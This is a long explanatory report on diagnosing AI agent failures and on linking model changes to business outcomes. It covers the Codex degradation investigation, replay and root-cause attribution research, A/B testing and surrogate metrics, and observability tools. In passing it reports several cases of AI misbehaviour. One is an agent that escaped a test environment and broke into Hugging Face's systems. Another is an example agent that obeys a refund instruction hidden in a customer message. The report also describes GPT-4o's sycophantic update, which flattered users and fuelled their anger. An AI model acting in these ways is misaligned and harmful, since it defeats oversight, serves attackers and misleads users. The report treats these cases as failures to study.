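Around the release of the model gpt-5-codex on 15 September 2025, users began to complain that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the Codex team, says the team investigated even though neither its own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem.

The team first improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the conversation and the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as customers. Engineers also removed over 60 feature flags. These flags turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, so two customers with the same version could be running different software.

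A separate group spent the week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. It found several problems:

| Problem | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse test results | Stopped using it |
| Compaction | Results got worse each time a session's history was summarised, and more sessions were using summaries | Avoided summaries of summaries; advised users to keep sessions short |
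| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and tried to recreate it | Planned limits on risky edits |
| Timeouts | The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Began work on better handling of long tasks |
| A bug in token selection | Answers switched language in the middle of a sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |

The hardware finding combined two kinds of evidence. The team trained statistical models to predict whether people would keep using Codex, based on details such as their hardware, software version and subscription. This showed only a correlation, because people on older hardware might have left for other reasons. The team also ran the same tests on each type of hardware, which gave more direct evidence.

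The team also ruled out several possible causes, including web search and two months of prompt changes. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model and found that one had added two line breaks to the model's input, but this didn't affect performance. It concluded that the cause was a combination of smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex, rather than a single large problem.

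### A cause the investigation missed

The list was incomplete. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a bug that shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI's report, and stayed in the product until January 2026.

Programs that Codex runs on a developer's computer may need settings that tell them where to find fast mathematical libraries. As a security measure, the new version of Codex deleted some of these settings as it started up. Affected programs still worked, but they used slower libraries, or the main processor instead of the graphics chip. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics chips.

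Fitch reported the bug on 8 January, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed the cause, mentioned slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

According to Fitch, OpenAI's diagnostics missed the bug because the code ran before any logging had started. OpenAI had also tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first faulty one, but those tests probably ran on machines that didn't need the deleted settings. If 1% of developers' setups depend on a setting, a team that tests 20 setups at random has an 82% chance of including none that do.

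OpenAI's general conclusion may still be right. The bug can't explain the complaints from September, because it shipped two weeks after they began, and it slowed down tools rather than changing the model. But some users did have one large problem with one cause, even if the complaints as a whole had many causes. An investigation that finds no single cause has ruled out only the causes it tested, in the setups it tested. Its report should list those causes and setups, along with the smallest effect the tests could have detected.

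### Why a replay may not repeat the failure

OpenAI could run its own tests repeatedly, but an investigator often starts with one bad conversation and wants to reproduce it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from a change in what the tools return. In a controlled replay, the agent gets the tool responses recorded in the original run. This works until the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time, because there is no recorded response for that call.

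The model may well generate a different question, because it samples its words at random. Even at temperature 0, its answers can vary with the load on the server. Thinking Machines show how to remove this effect by adding numbers in the same order at any batch size, which may slow the calculations. A retailer could do this if it runs its own model, but if it rents one, it depends on the provider to do so.

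A replay can fail to reproduce the original run even when no model takes part. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) exactly repeated the agent's recorded actions from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With settings reconstructed from the records, only 42 runs produced the same printed output, database changes and test results as before. When they reset the random-number generator before every action, 68 did.

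Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as different expiry times on login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only databases and test results, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. But two replays can pass every check and still differ. In one case, two replays had the same output, database and test result, yet the next password reset stored different codes because their random-number generators were in different states. An investigator who continues from the end of a replay may therefore get a different result for a reason that no check revealed.

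A failure is easier to reproduce by replaying the recorded steps up to the mistake and then letting the agent run live. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 536 failed runs of three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. Starting again from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and replaying up to the mistake did so 81% of the time. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three recorded steps, and 26 points when it covered at least nine. Outside websites could still respond differently during a replay. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because the system was sending too many requests.

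### Checking that a repair works

When a rerun can succeed by chance, one success is weak evidence that a repair worked. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 originally successful runs three times each, with the system unchanged and the temperature at 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed.

A rerun can also produce the right answer without fixing anything. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents had retrieved didn't contain the data. In a rerun, the system passed by answering 30%, with a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns.

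Suppose one long chat with the refund assistant ends in a wrong decision 32% of the time. Even without a repair, a single rerun has a 68% chance of going well. Eight good reruns in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the repair had no effect, so they are reasonable evidence that it worked. If the chat went wrong only 10% of the time, staff would need 29 good reruns in a row for similar evidence. Staff should also rerun the unrepaired version, in case the failure has stopped for some other reason.

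Staff should choose the chats to replay at random, as they did when comparing the summaries. If they replay only the chats that failed, some of those will have failed by chance, and the results will tend to improve even if the repair does nothing.

After a repair, the recorded failure can become a permanent regression test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some parts of an incident from the record and runs the others live with the new code. For the double refund, the test would replay the model's second request for $240 and run the repaired refund tool against a simulated payment service. The test passes if the tool does not issue a second refund. If the test replayed the tool's response as well, the repaired code would never run. Using simulated models, Chawla and Koul deliberately added faults to the safeguards for six recorded failures. Their tests caught every fault that let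 the unsafe action through, while tests that replayed everything caught none.

### How well AI finds the faulty step

Reading traces takes a long time, especially when agents work for hours. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's models that escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and later readings found evidence that earlier ones had missed.

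Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the step that caused a failure, at first with poor results. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2%. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the best model scored 11% on 148 long traces that people had annotated.

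Models have improved since then, mostly on short traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the shorter traces, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 longer traces, so the best and worst models differed by about four traces in that group.

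In tests by Raj and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 14% on TRAIL with a single reading, on a measure that requires both the right location and the right kind of error. They found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the evidence unread. When they told the model three times to challenge its answer and look for new evidence, its score rose to 21%. The same prompts helped on other long traces, but on short ones they often led the model to abandon a correct answer, because little was left to read.

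Finding the cause is harder still in runs as long as those agents now produce. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step that caused the failure in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It identified the responsible role in 51.1%, but always guessing the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. A stronger model might do better.

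Human annotators also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators marked the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a low score may still partly reflect unclear questions.

Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw logs of Who&When and found that 26 of its 58 longer runs had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The reference answers for the blocked runs usually name an agent that had nothing to do with the blocked request. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but a model that correctly named the blocked request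 as the cause would have lost marks.

Better records help models find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models either full traces or only what the agents had written, without the agents' inputs or the description of the system. The models found the right step in 30% of cases with the full traces and 17% with only the agents' writing. Letting the models rerun parts of the system raised the 30% only to 33%.

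A model's answer is therefore a lead for staff to test, but it can still save time. In Luan and colleagues' experiments, a model looked for suspicious steps in failed runs, and the system retried from those steps with advice about the suspected problem. This rescued 20% of the failed runs in one attempt, compared with 4% when the system intervened at a random step and 7% when it restarted up to three times.

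### The first wrong step and the decisive one

One reason people disagree about the faulty step is that a run can contain several mistakes. Suppose a long refund chat goes like this:

1. The harness writes a summary that leaves out the purchase date.
2. The assistant assumes that the purchase is too old, instead of looking up the order again.
3. A second model, whose job is to check refusals against the order, approves the refusal.
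4. The assistant tells the customer that she can't have a refund.

LongRCA Bench looks for the earliest decisive error that no later step repairs, which here is the summary. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. They would choose the second model's approval, because that model should have caught the mistake. The customer sees only the final message, which reports a decision the system had already made.

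An early mistake can also turn out not to matter. If the assistant had looked up the order again, the missing date would have done no harm. Wang and colleagues used Claude to find where the fatal error began in 88 of the Who&When runs and compared the results with the steps people had marked as decisive. The error began earlier than the marked step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and later in 11. In most of those 11, the marked step was a real mistake that the agents later corrected, and a different mistake caused the failure. Nobody has yet checked Claude's annotations against a human's.

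*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents and found that their failures also typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

Experiments can help find the step that committed an agent to a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey and then calls the refund tool. The tool call pays the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent has already made. Shah's method has the agent choose again many times at each step and measures how often the run still ends badly. Choosing again at an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again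 still changes the outcome.

That rule doesn't work well when a failure needs two mistakes. In the long refund chat, either a better summary or a second look at the order would have prevented the refusal, so each mistake seems fully responsible when staff test it separately. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much difference each mistake makes over every order in which they could be added. Only the mistake added second makes a difference, and each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so the summary mistake and the missing lookup each get half the responsibility. The method gave nearly the correct split in an artificial test in which Shah had planted the causes, but Shah has not tested it on failures from real products.

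The exact split matters less when choosing a repair. Either change would have prevented this refusal, so the retailer can start with the one that would prevent the most other failures. Looking up the order again before every refusal would probably protect customers from other bad summaries too.

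## Connecting model behaviour to business outcomes

Repairing the summaries should reduce the refund assistant's wrong decisions, but the retailer still won't know whether customers are better off or whether it is saving money. To find out, it needs to measure an outcome, meaning a result it cares about for its own sake, and estimate how much of that result the assistant caused.

### Choosing an outcome

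Companies often judge a support assistant by the share of requests it closes without staff, because the figure is available immediately and seems to track costs. Suppose the retailer edits the prompt so that the assistant tries harder to settle requests by itself:

| Out of 100,000 new requests | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closed without staff | 60,000 (60%) | 66,000 (66%) |
| Customer returns within a week | 6,000 (10% of those closed) | 13,200 (20% of those closed) |
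| Lasting resolutions | 54,000 (54%) | 52,800 (52.8%) |
| Requests that staff handle in the end | 46,000 | 47,200 |

The dashboard shows a gain of six percentage points, but lasting resolutions have fallen by 1.2 points. If every returning customer ends up with staff, they have 1,200 more requests to handle. At $5 per request, the apparent gain would save $30,000, but the change has added $6,000 to the cost.

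Lasting resolution is therefore a better outcome to measure than closure. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses a similar outcome for an imaginary support agent: the agent resolves the problem without handing it to a person, and the customer doesn't get in touch again within seven days. But if the retailer counts every closed request without a repeat contact as a lasting resolution, the count will include customers who gave up after a wrong refusal and customers who got refunds they weren't owed. The retailer still needs the error rate from its graded sample to catch both.

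Satisfaction scores have a different weakness. A company can usually raise satisfaction with its AI by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff, which lowers the share of requests the AI handles alone. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes support agents at the bank Nubank.

Before a trial, the retailer should write down which outcome it will use to judge the trial and which other measures must not get worse. Otherwise somebody can choose whichever measure looks best after seeing the results.

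### Matching outcomes to traces

A returning customer may use the chat again, phone or send an email, and each channel leaves a record in a different system. The retailer can connect these records to the original trace only if they share a join key with it, such as the order number.

Failing to match returning customers to their original chats can reverse the result. Suppose half of the returning customers phone, and the phone records have no order numbers. The retailer then measures return rates of 5% for the old prompt and 10% for the new one, instead of 10% and 20%, and lasting resolutions appear to rise from 57% to 59.4%. In this example, the new prompt looks better whenever the retailer matches fewer than five in six returns. Staff can estimate the match rate by taking a random sample of phone calls and searching for the original chats by hand.

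Checking too early has the same effect. If a third of returns happen in the first two days, a team that checks after two days will see a lasting resolution rate of 58% under the old prompt and 61.6% under the new one. The retailer should count only requests that are at least a week old.

Some outcomes take months to observe. The travel site Booking.com has a model that predicts whether a guest will write a review, but the outcome may not be known until months later, after the guest's stay. Tracing systems therefore need a way to add information to old records. Conffab's *How Canva built an Agentic Support Experience using Langfuse Observability* describes how the design company Canva attaches delayed events, such as user feedback, to the original traces.

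### Estimating what the change caused

The effect of the new prompt is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome if every customer got the new prompt − average outcome if every customer got the old one

No customer gets both prompts for the same request, so the retailer has to estimate at least one of these averages from other customers. This estimate can be confounded, meaning that something else affects both the prompt a customer gets and the outcome. If the retailer compares this week with last week, a sale in one of those weeks may explain the difference. If it compares requests that the assistant closed with those that staff handled, the assistant will look good because staff get the harder cases.

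| Method | What it compares | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison (A/B test) | Customers whom software assigns to each prompt at random | One customer's prompt doesn't affect another customer's outcome | Both groups wait in the same queue for staff, or customers share tricks online |
| Held-out group | A small random group that keeps the old version for months, and everyone else | The old version keeps working as it did, and customers stay in their group | The provider retires the old model, or customers open new accounts |
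| Staged rollout by region | The change over time in regions with the new prompt, and in regions without it | Without the new prompt, both would have changed by the same amount | One region has a sale or a postal strike |
| Surrogate measure | A test score or early signal under each version, in place of the outcome | Effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome for this kind of change | The change is of a new kind, or the team has started to optimise the surrogate |

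In a randomised comparison, the retailer should assign prompts by customer rather than by conversation. Otherwise someone who got the new prompt on Monday might come back on Thursday and get the old one.

The trial also has to be large enough to detect a change in the outcome that matters. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the retailer needs only about 1,000 requests in each group to detect the rise in closures, but about 27,100 to detect the fall in lasting resolutions. A small trial could therefore confirm the rise in closures shown on the dashboard but miss the fall in lasting resolutions. However, detecting the rise in returns takes only about 260 requests per group, so even a small trial would give a warning if somebody checked returns. If the retailer splits all its traffic evenly for a week, it can expect to estimate the effect on lasting resolutions at −1.2 points,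 with a 95% interval from −1.8 to −0.6.

Booking.com made such trials more efficient by comparing outcomes only in cases where the two models disagree. Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. The models then differ in only about 15% of cases, and the other 85% add noise. If the retailer can run both versions in the background to find the cases where they differ, it may need roughly 15% as much traffic.

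A held-out group helps measure slow effects, such as customers learning over several months that the assistant is stubborn, which may lead them to ask for a person immediately. If the retailer holds out 2% of customers, it can estimate that group's rate of lasting resolutions to within about 2.2 percentage points after one week and 0.6 after thirteen weeks. The retailer shouldn't leave people on a version with a known serious fault just to continue the comparison.

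Nubank releases new agents to between 1% and 5% of traffic at first. If software chooses those customers at random, each stage of the rollout is a small randomised trial. If a company goes region by region instead, it has to subtract whatever would have happened anyway:

effect = (change in regions with the new prompt) − (change in regions without it)

Suppose the rate of lasting resolutions rises from 54% to 54.5% in the north, which has the new prompt, and from 52% to 53.7% in the south, which doesn't. The prompt's estimated effect is 0.5 − 1.7 = −1.2 percentage points, even though the north improved.

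### Corrections by staff and harm to other people

Business outcomes can look good because staff are correcting an AI assistant's mistakes. Suppose a retailer's AI assistant wrongly refuses 1,200 refunds a week and staff reverse 900 of them, so 300 customers lose money. If the retailer cuts the review team and staff reverse only 450, 750 customers lose money even though the assistant hasn't changed. If wrong refusals instead double to 2,400 and staff work harder to reverse 2,100, 300 customers still lose money, and only the staff notice that the assistant is making more mistakes. The retailer should therefore record the assistant's decision, any correction and the final result separately.

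Some harm doesn't appear in the company's metrics because it falls on somebody else. If the retailer also hosts independent sellers, a wrong refund may come out of a seller's account, while the customer is happy and the request counts as a lasting resolution. A rise in the average can also hide a fall for customers who write in a second language. Randomisation doesn't solve either problem, since it gives unbiased estimates only of the outcomes the retailer measures. The retailer has to measure sellers' losses as a separate outcome, and it has to choose important groups of customers before the trial and report their results separately.

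### Do better test scores lead to better outcomes?

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports no correlation between how much new models at Booking.com improved on the previous model's offline score and how much a business measure changed in randomised trials. The models ranked or classified things for travellers. Companies would like to rely on offline scores because live trials take time and expose customers to possible faults.

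Motohashi's slides about the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), list possible reasons. A model may have little room left to improve, or it may have become good at attracting clicks that lead to nothing further. Customers may also find very accurate predictions unsettling. None of the models in the paper was a language model, so the result is a reason for caution about today's assistants but not an estimate of how they perform.

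Recent studies of language models are more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between an offline score and the rate of "love" reactions from users across ten versions of a chat model. But the score came from a model trained to predict those same reactions, and the paper cautions that not every signal works this well.

Gupta and colleagues tested ten versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent against an older system. They measured satisfaction as the share of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not. The two versions that improved most in offline tests, where their failure rates fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, gained about 37 points in satisfaction. A version that had barely improved offline gained almost nothing. However, the team rejected versions with poor offline scores before they reached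 customers, so nobody knows whether any of those would have done well.

In a follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers talked to four versions of the agent that Nubank had already deployed. Failure rates in simulation correlated at 0.74 with those in real conversations. With only four versions, unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly about a quarter of the time.

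Their live trials are stronger evidence:

| Change at Nubank | Requests handled without staff | Satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| A new agent, developed with simulation, replaces the old one | +4.9 points (4.1 to 5.7) | +36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6) |
| An open-weight model replaces the new agent's original model | +8.8 points (8.0 to 9.7) | −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6) |

The trials show that versions chosen with the help of simulation can do well with customers, but they do not show that simulation led to better choices than another method would have. The self-service measure counts sessions that customers finished without asking for a person. Like the retailer's dashboard, it does not track whether those customers came back the following week.

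### When a test can replace a trial

These correlations are also less useful than they look for deciding about a single change. Schultzberg argues for checking whether, across many past changes of the same kind, a change's effect on the test score predicts its effect on the outcome. Medical researchers face the same issue with surrogates, quick measurements that stand in for slow outcomes such as survival. A blood marker can correlate with survival across patients even if drugs that improve the marker don't help anyone live longer.

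Schultzberg turns this into a rule. A team releases a change without a trial only if

P(true effect on the outcome ≤ 0, given the change in the test score) ≤ 10%

and drops it without a trial only if the chance of a positive effect is at most 10%. In his example, the test score explains 60% of the variation in true effects. The team should then release a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. That settles about a fifth of changes, and the rest still need a trial. So even a fairly good surrogate saves only some of the work.

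To apply the rule, a team has to estimate the relationship from past trials, and measurement noise makes that relationship look weaker than it is. In the same example, noise reduces the apparent share from 60% to 24%. Schultzberg gives a correction, but it doesn't help if a machine grader treats the two versions differently. If the grader is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a decline of 0.25 points. Grading more answers reduces the uncertainty around that estimate but doesn't remove the error.

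Mixing different kinds of change can also make the score and the outcome look related when they aren't. If model upgrades tend to improve both a lot, while prompt edits barely affect either, the score will seem to predict the outcome even if it doesn't predict which prompt edits improve it. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the score explains none of the variation within either of two groups but 81% of it when the groups are pooled.

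In a Meta study, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) chose a prediction method, then applied it unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests of a chat assistant. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes it found. The method scored 81.1% and never called a significant change in the wrong direction. Using the raw score from their engagement model instead gave an F1 of 34.3% and 31 wrong-direction calls.

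All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, and the method corrected them largely because it also used information about which model was in the higher tier. Among the 78 comparisons within a tier, which are more like a prompt edit, the method scored 66.7%, compared with 63.0% for the raw score, a difference that could be due to chance.

Meta also used engagement as its outcome. Li and colleagues trained the underlying model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Meta counts it as a success when a user comes back quickly, but when a customer comes back quickly to the refund assistant, it usually means the first answer failed. The retailer therefore can't use another company's surrogate without checking what it predicts.

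Sometimes a score predicts nothing useful. Schultzberg tested 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy, using a language model to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. By his rule, a headline could skip the trial only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The weak relationship isn't surprising, because clarity and clicks are different goals, but a team that had checked only whether the ratings were consistent would have missed it.

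A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome after a team adopts it. Once the retailer releases high-scoring changes without trials, it no longer learns whether high scores lead to lasting resolutions. Schultzberg recommends still testing a random share of those changes in trials.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o had good results in offline tests and a live trial, but the company had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

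The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

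Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

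The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The case shows one problem with relying on outcome metrics alone, even when customers like a product and keep using it. The evidence was partly circular, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better user feedback, and it lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A good result on that measure could show that the training had worked without showing that the answers were better for users. Similarly, if the retailer tunes its prompt to close more requests, a higher closure rate isn't independent evidence that the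 prompt is good.

A defender of outcome metrics could reply that OpenAI measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly supports this. In it, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer trial might well have caught the users who grew tired of flattery. But it could still have missed users who were happy with bad advice, and it would not have counted a relative who suffered when ChatGPT encouraged a user's anger. Serious harm to a few users also barely changes an average.

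Repeated A/B tests can add to the problem even if nobody intends it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares releasing only updates that improve retention to a step of reinforcement learning, because both keep whatever raises the score. After many updates, the product may become good at keeping users in ways nobody chose.

Developers therefore need to check behaviour directly as well as measure outcomes, and somebody needs the authority to stop a release. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. This will hold back some sound updates, because testers' doubts are sometimes wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable those doubts are. Better release checks also won't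 remove the tendency towards sycophancy, which experts told Fortune (2025) affects the whole industry and has no easy fix.

### FRAME's proposal for measuring AI in real use

Few companies have as many users to experiment on as OpenAI or Meta. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a shared alternative called FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. FRAME focuses on user entropy, the paper's term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work.

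In FRAME's "testing sandbox", thousands of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they ignored an answer or gave up. Software would also run scripted chats for the same tasks. People and a language model would then label both sets of results using the same guide, and comparing them would show what scripted tests miss. For example, participants testing a refund assistant might abandon the chat when it asks for an order number they can't find.

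A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six groups of indicators: use of the system, patterns of interaction, access for different groups, signs of risk, value to the organisation, and wider effects on society. Several cover harm that a company's own dashboard would leave out, such as the extra work some groups must do to get the same result.

The weakest part of FRAME is its link to business value. FRAME would not use organisations' internal data, which protects privacy but excludes actual refunds, complaints and staff costs. A participant with an imaginary coffee machine has no money at stake and won't phone next week if the refund doesn't arrive. Schwartz and Waters say the indicators of value may connect participants' behaviour to a sponsor's existing business measures, but they don't explain how. They leave the formulas for later and report no results from the sandbox.

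Sponsors would pay for trials and detailed results, with rules to keep them from influencing FRAME's methods or what it publishes. If FRAME works as planned, it could help a retailer compare assistants before buying one. The retailer would still need its own trial to find out how the assistant affected its customers and costs.

### Surveys of return on AI spending

Schwartz and Waters start by claiming that many generative AI projects have stalled or failed to deliver meaningful value. They cite *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA. The report covers six months of research and describes its findings as preliminary, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about whether AI pays.

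Other surveys do not measure return. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function, up from 55% a year earlier. This shows that adoption rose, but a company can adopt a tool that loses money. The paper also cites a survey of US federal agencies in which only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. However, 41% were still running small pilots, so the low figure may be mostly because the programmes were young.

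Even a survey that asks directly about savings can be wrong, because respondents may not know how much was saved. The retailer's manager could honestly report a saving of $30,000 a week, based on the dashboard, from a change that actually costs $6,000. Asking a thousand managers with similar dashboards would not correct the error. Surveys can also understate savings if the benefits appear in a budget that the respondent doesn't see.

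Field experiments give better evidence if the comparison fits the question. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised trials of seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer. One trial gave a chatbot to some of the 44,614 shoppers who asked for help before buying, while the control group got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The trial can therefore show what a chatbot adds for a company that would otherwise offer no help, but not what happens when a chatbot replaces staff.

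Many organisations never run a comparison. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law firm that piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring its effect on productivity or profit. They also describe a law school whose draft contract for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed after last-minute negotiations. The retailer should check for such a clause before signing, because it could rule out every trial described here.

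## What current observability tools cover and what they miss

The retailer doesn't have to build everything itself, because many companies sell software that records and monitors AI systems. It needs eight things from this software: a stored forecast, the identity of the running configuration, complete traces, quality grades with a known error, detection of changes, help finding causes, outcomes matched to traces, and evidence an outsider can check. Current products are good at recording steps and raising alarms, but they help much less with forecasts, causes, business outcomes and outside checks.

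### Three families of tools

General application monitoring tools, such as those from Datadog, Dynatrace and New Relic, follow requests through ordinary software and measure speed, errors and cost. Older machine-learning monitoring tools, such as NannyML and Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, compare a model's inputs and predictions with a reference dataset. Tracing and evaluation platforms for language models, such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Braintrust, record prompts, answers and tool calls, and many can use another model to grade them.

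The families increasingly overlap. The *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith as application monitoring adapted to model calls. *Is Your Observability Stack Just Monitoring in Disguise?* (2026), a page dated 10 November from the general monitoring vendor Honeycomb, advertises tracing across AI workflows, anomaly detection and AI assistants that investigate problems. The page's article is about vendors who rebrand monitoring as observability, so buyers can't rely on the "observability" label.

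The tool families would show the retailer very different things about its summary fault, in which shortened summaries left out the purchase date and caused wrong decisions in long chats. General application monitoring would probably show nothing unusual, because every step finished on time and without an error. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from medical scheduling. A patient asks an assistant to keep an appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the assistant cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, so a monitor that looks for failed calls would miss the mistake.

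Older machine-learning monitoring would probably miss the summary fault too. The inputs look normal, and even if all 240 extra errors a week were refusals, the share of conversations ending in a refusal would rise by only 0.24 percentage points.

A language-model platform would store the summary itself, so an engineer who opened an affected trace could see that the date was missing. But someone would first have to find an affected trace among 100,000. A model grader could flag the incorrect refusals if it also received the order record. If it received only the text the assistant had, it would lack the purchase date too and might well pass the refusal.

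### What the products supply

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest survey of these products. It reviews 37 academic sources and 57 others, mostly vendors' websites, and lists 60 tools. It divides an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers, and the application and business around them. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Five of those eight are the product websites of Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise. A product that monitors something in four layers can still leave large gaps in each.

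In June 2026, Wang and colleagues compared 17 observability tools for agents. They checked which metrics each tool collects and whether it collects logs and traces, but did not compare support for forecasts, causes or business outcomes. Many of the tools also manage test datasets, track experiments and run evaluations. HoneyHive lets engineers define their own spans, which the retailer could use to record when the harness summarises a chat.

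Neither review tested products against the eight requirements, so the verdicts below are judgements based on the features the reviews describe. "Missing" means that neither review describes a feature that meets the requirement, though some product may have one.

| Requirement | Verdict | What products supply | What the retailer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored forecast | Missing | Baselines and alert thresholds in all three families; stored test sets in language-model platforms | Predicted error rates with ranges and conditions, dated before release |
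| Configuration identity | Possible with extra work | Model names and custom labels on traces | The configuration record number on every trace; probes for unannounced changes |
| Complete traces | Commonly supported for steps; extra work for their contents | Model and tool calls, mainly in language-model platforms and newer general monitoring | Retrieved text, permissions, and the state of the order before and after |
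| Graded quality with known error | Possible with extra work | Model graders and screens for human review, mainly in language-model platforms | A random sample, staff labels and a correction for the grader's mistakes |
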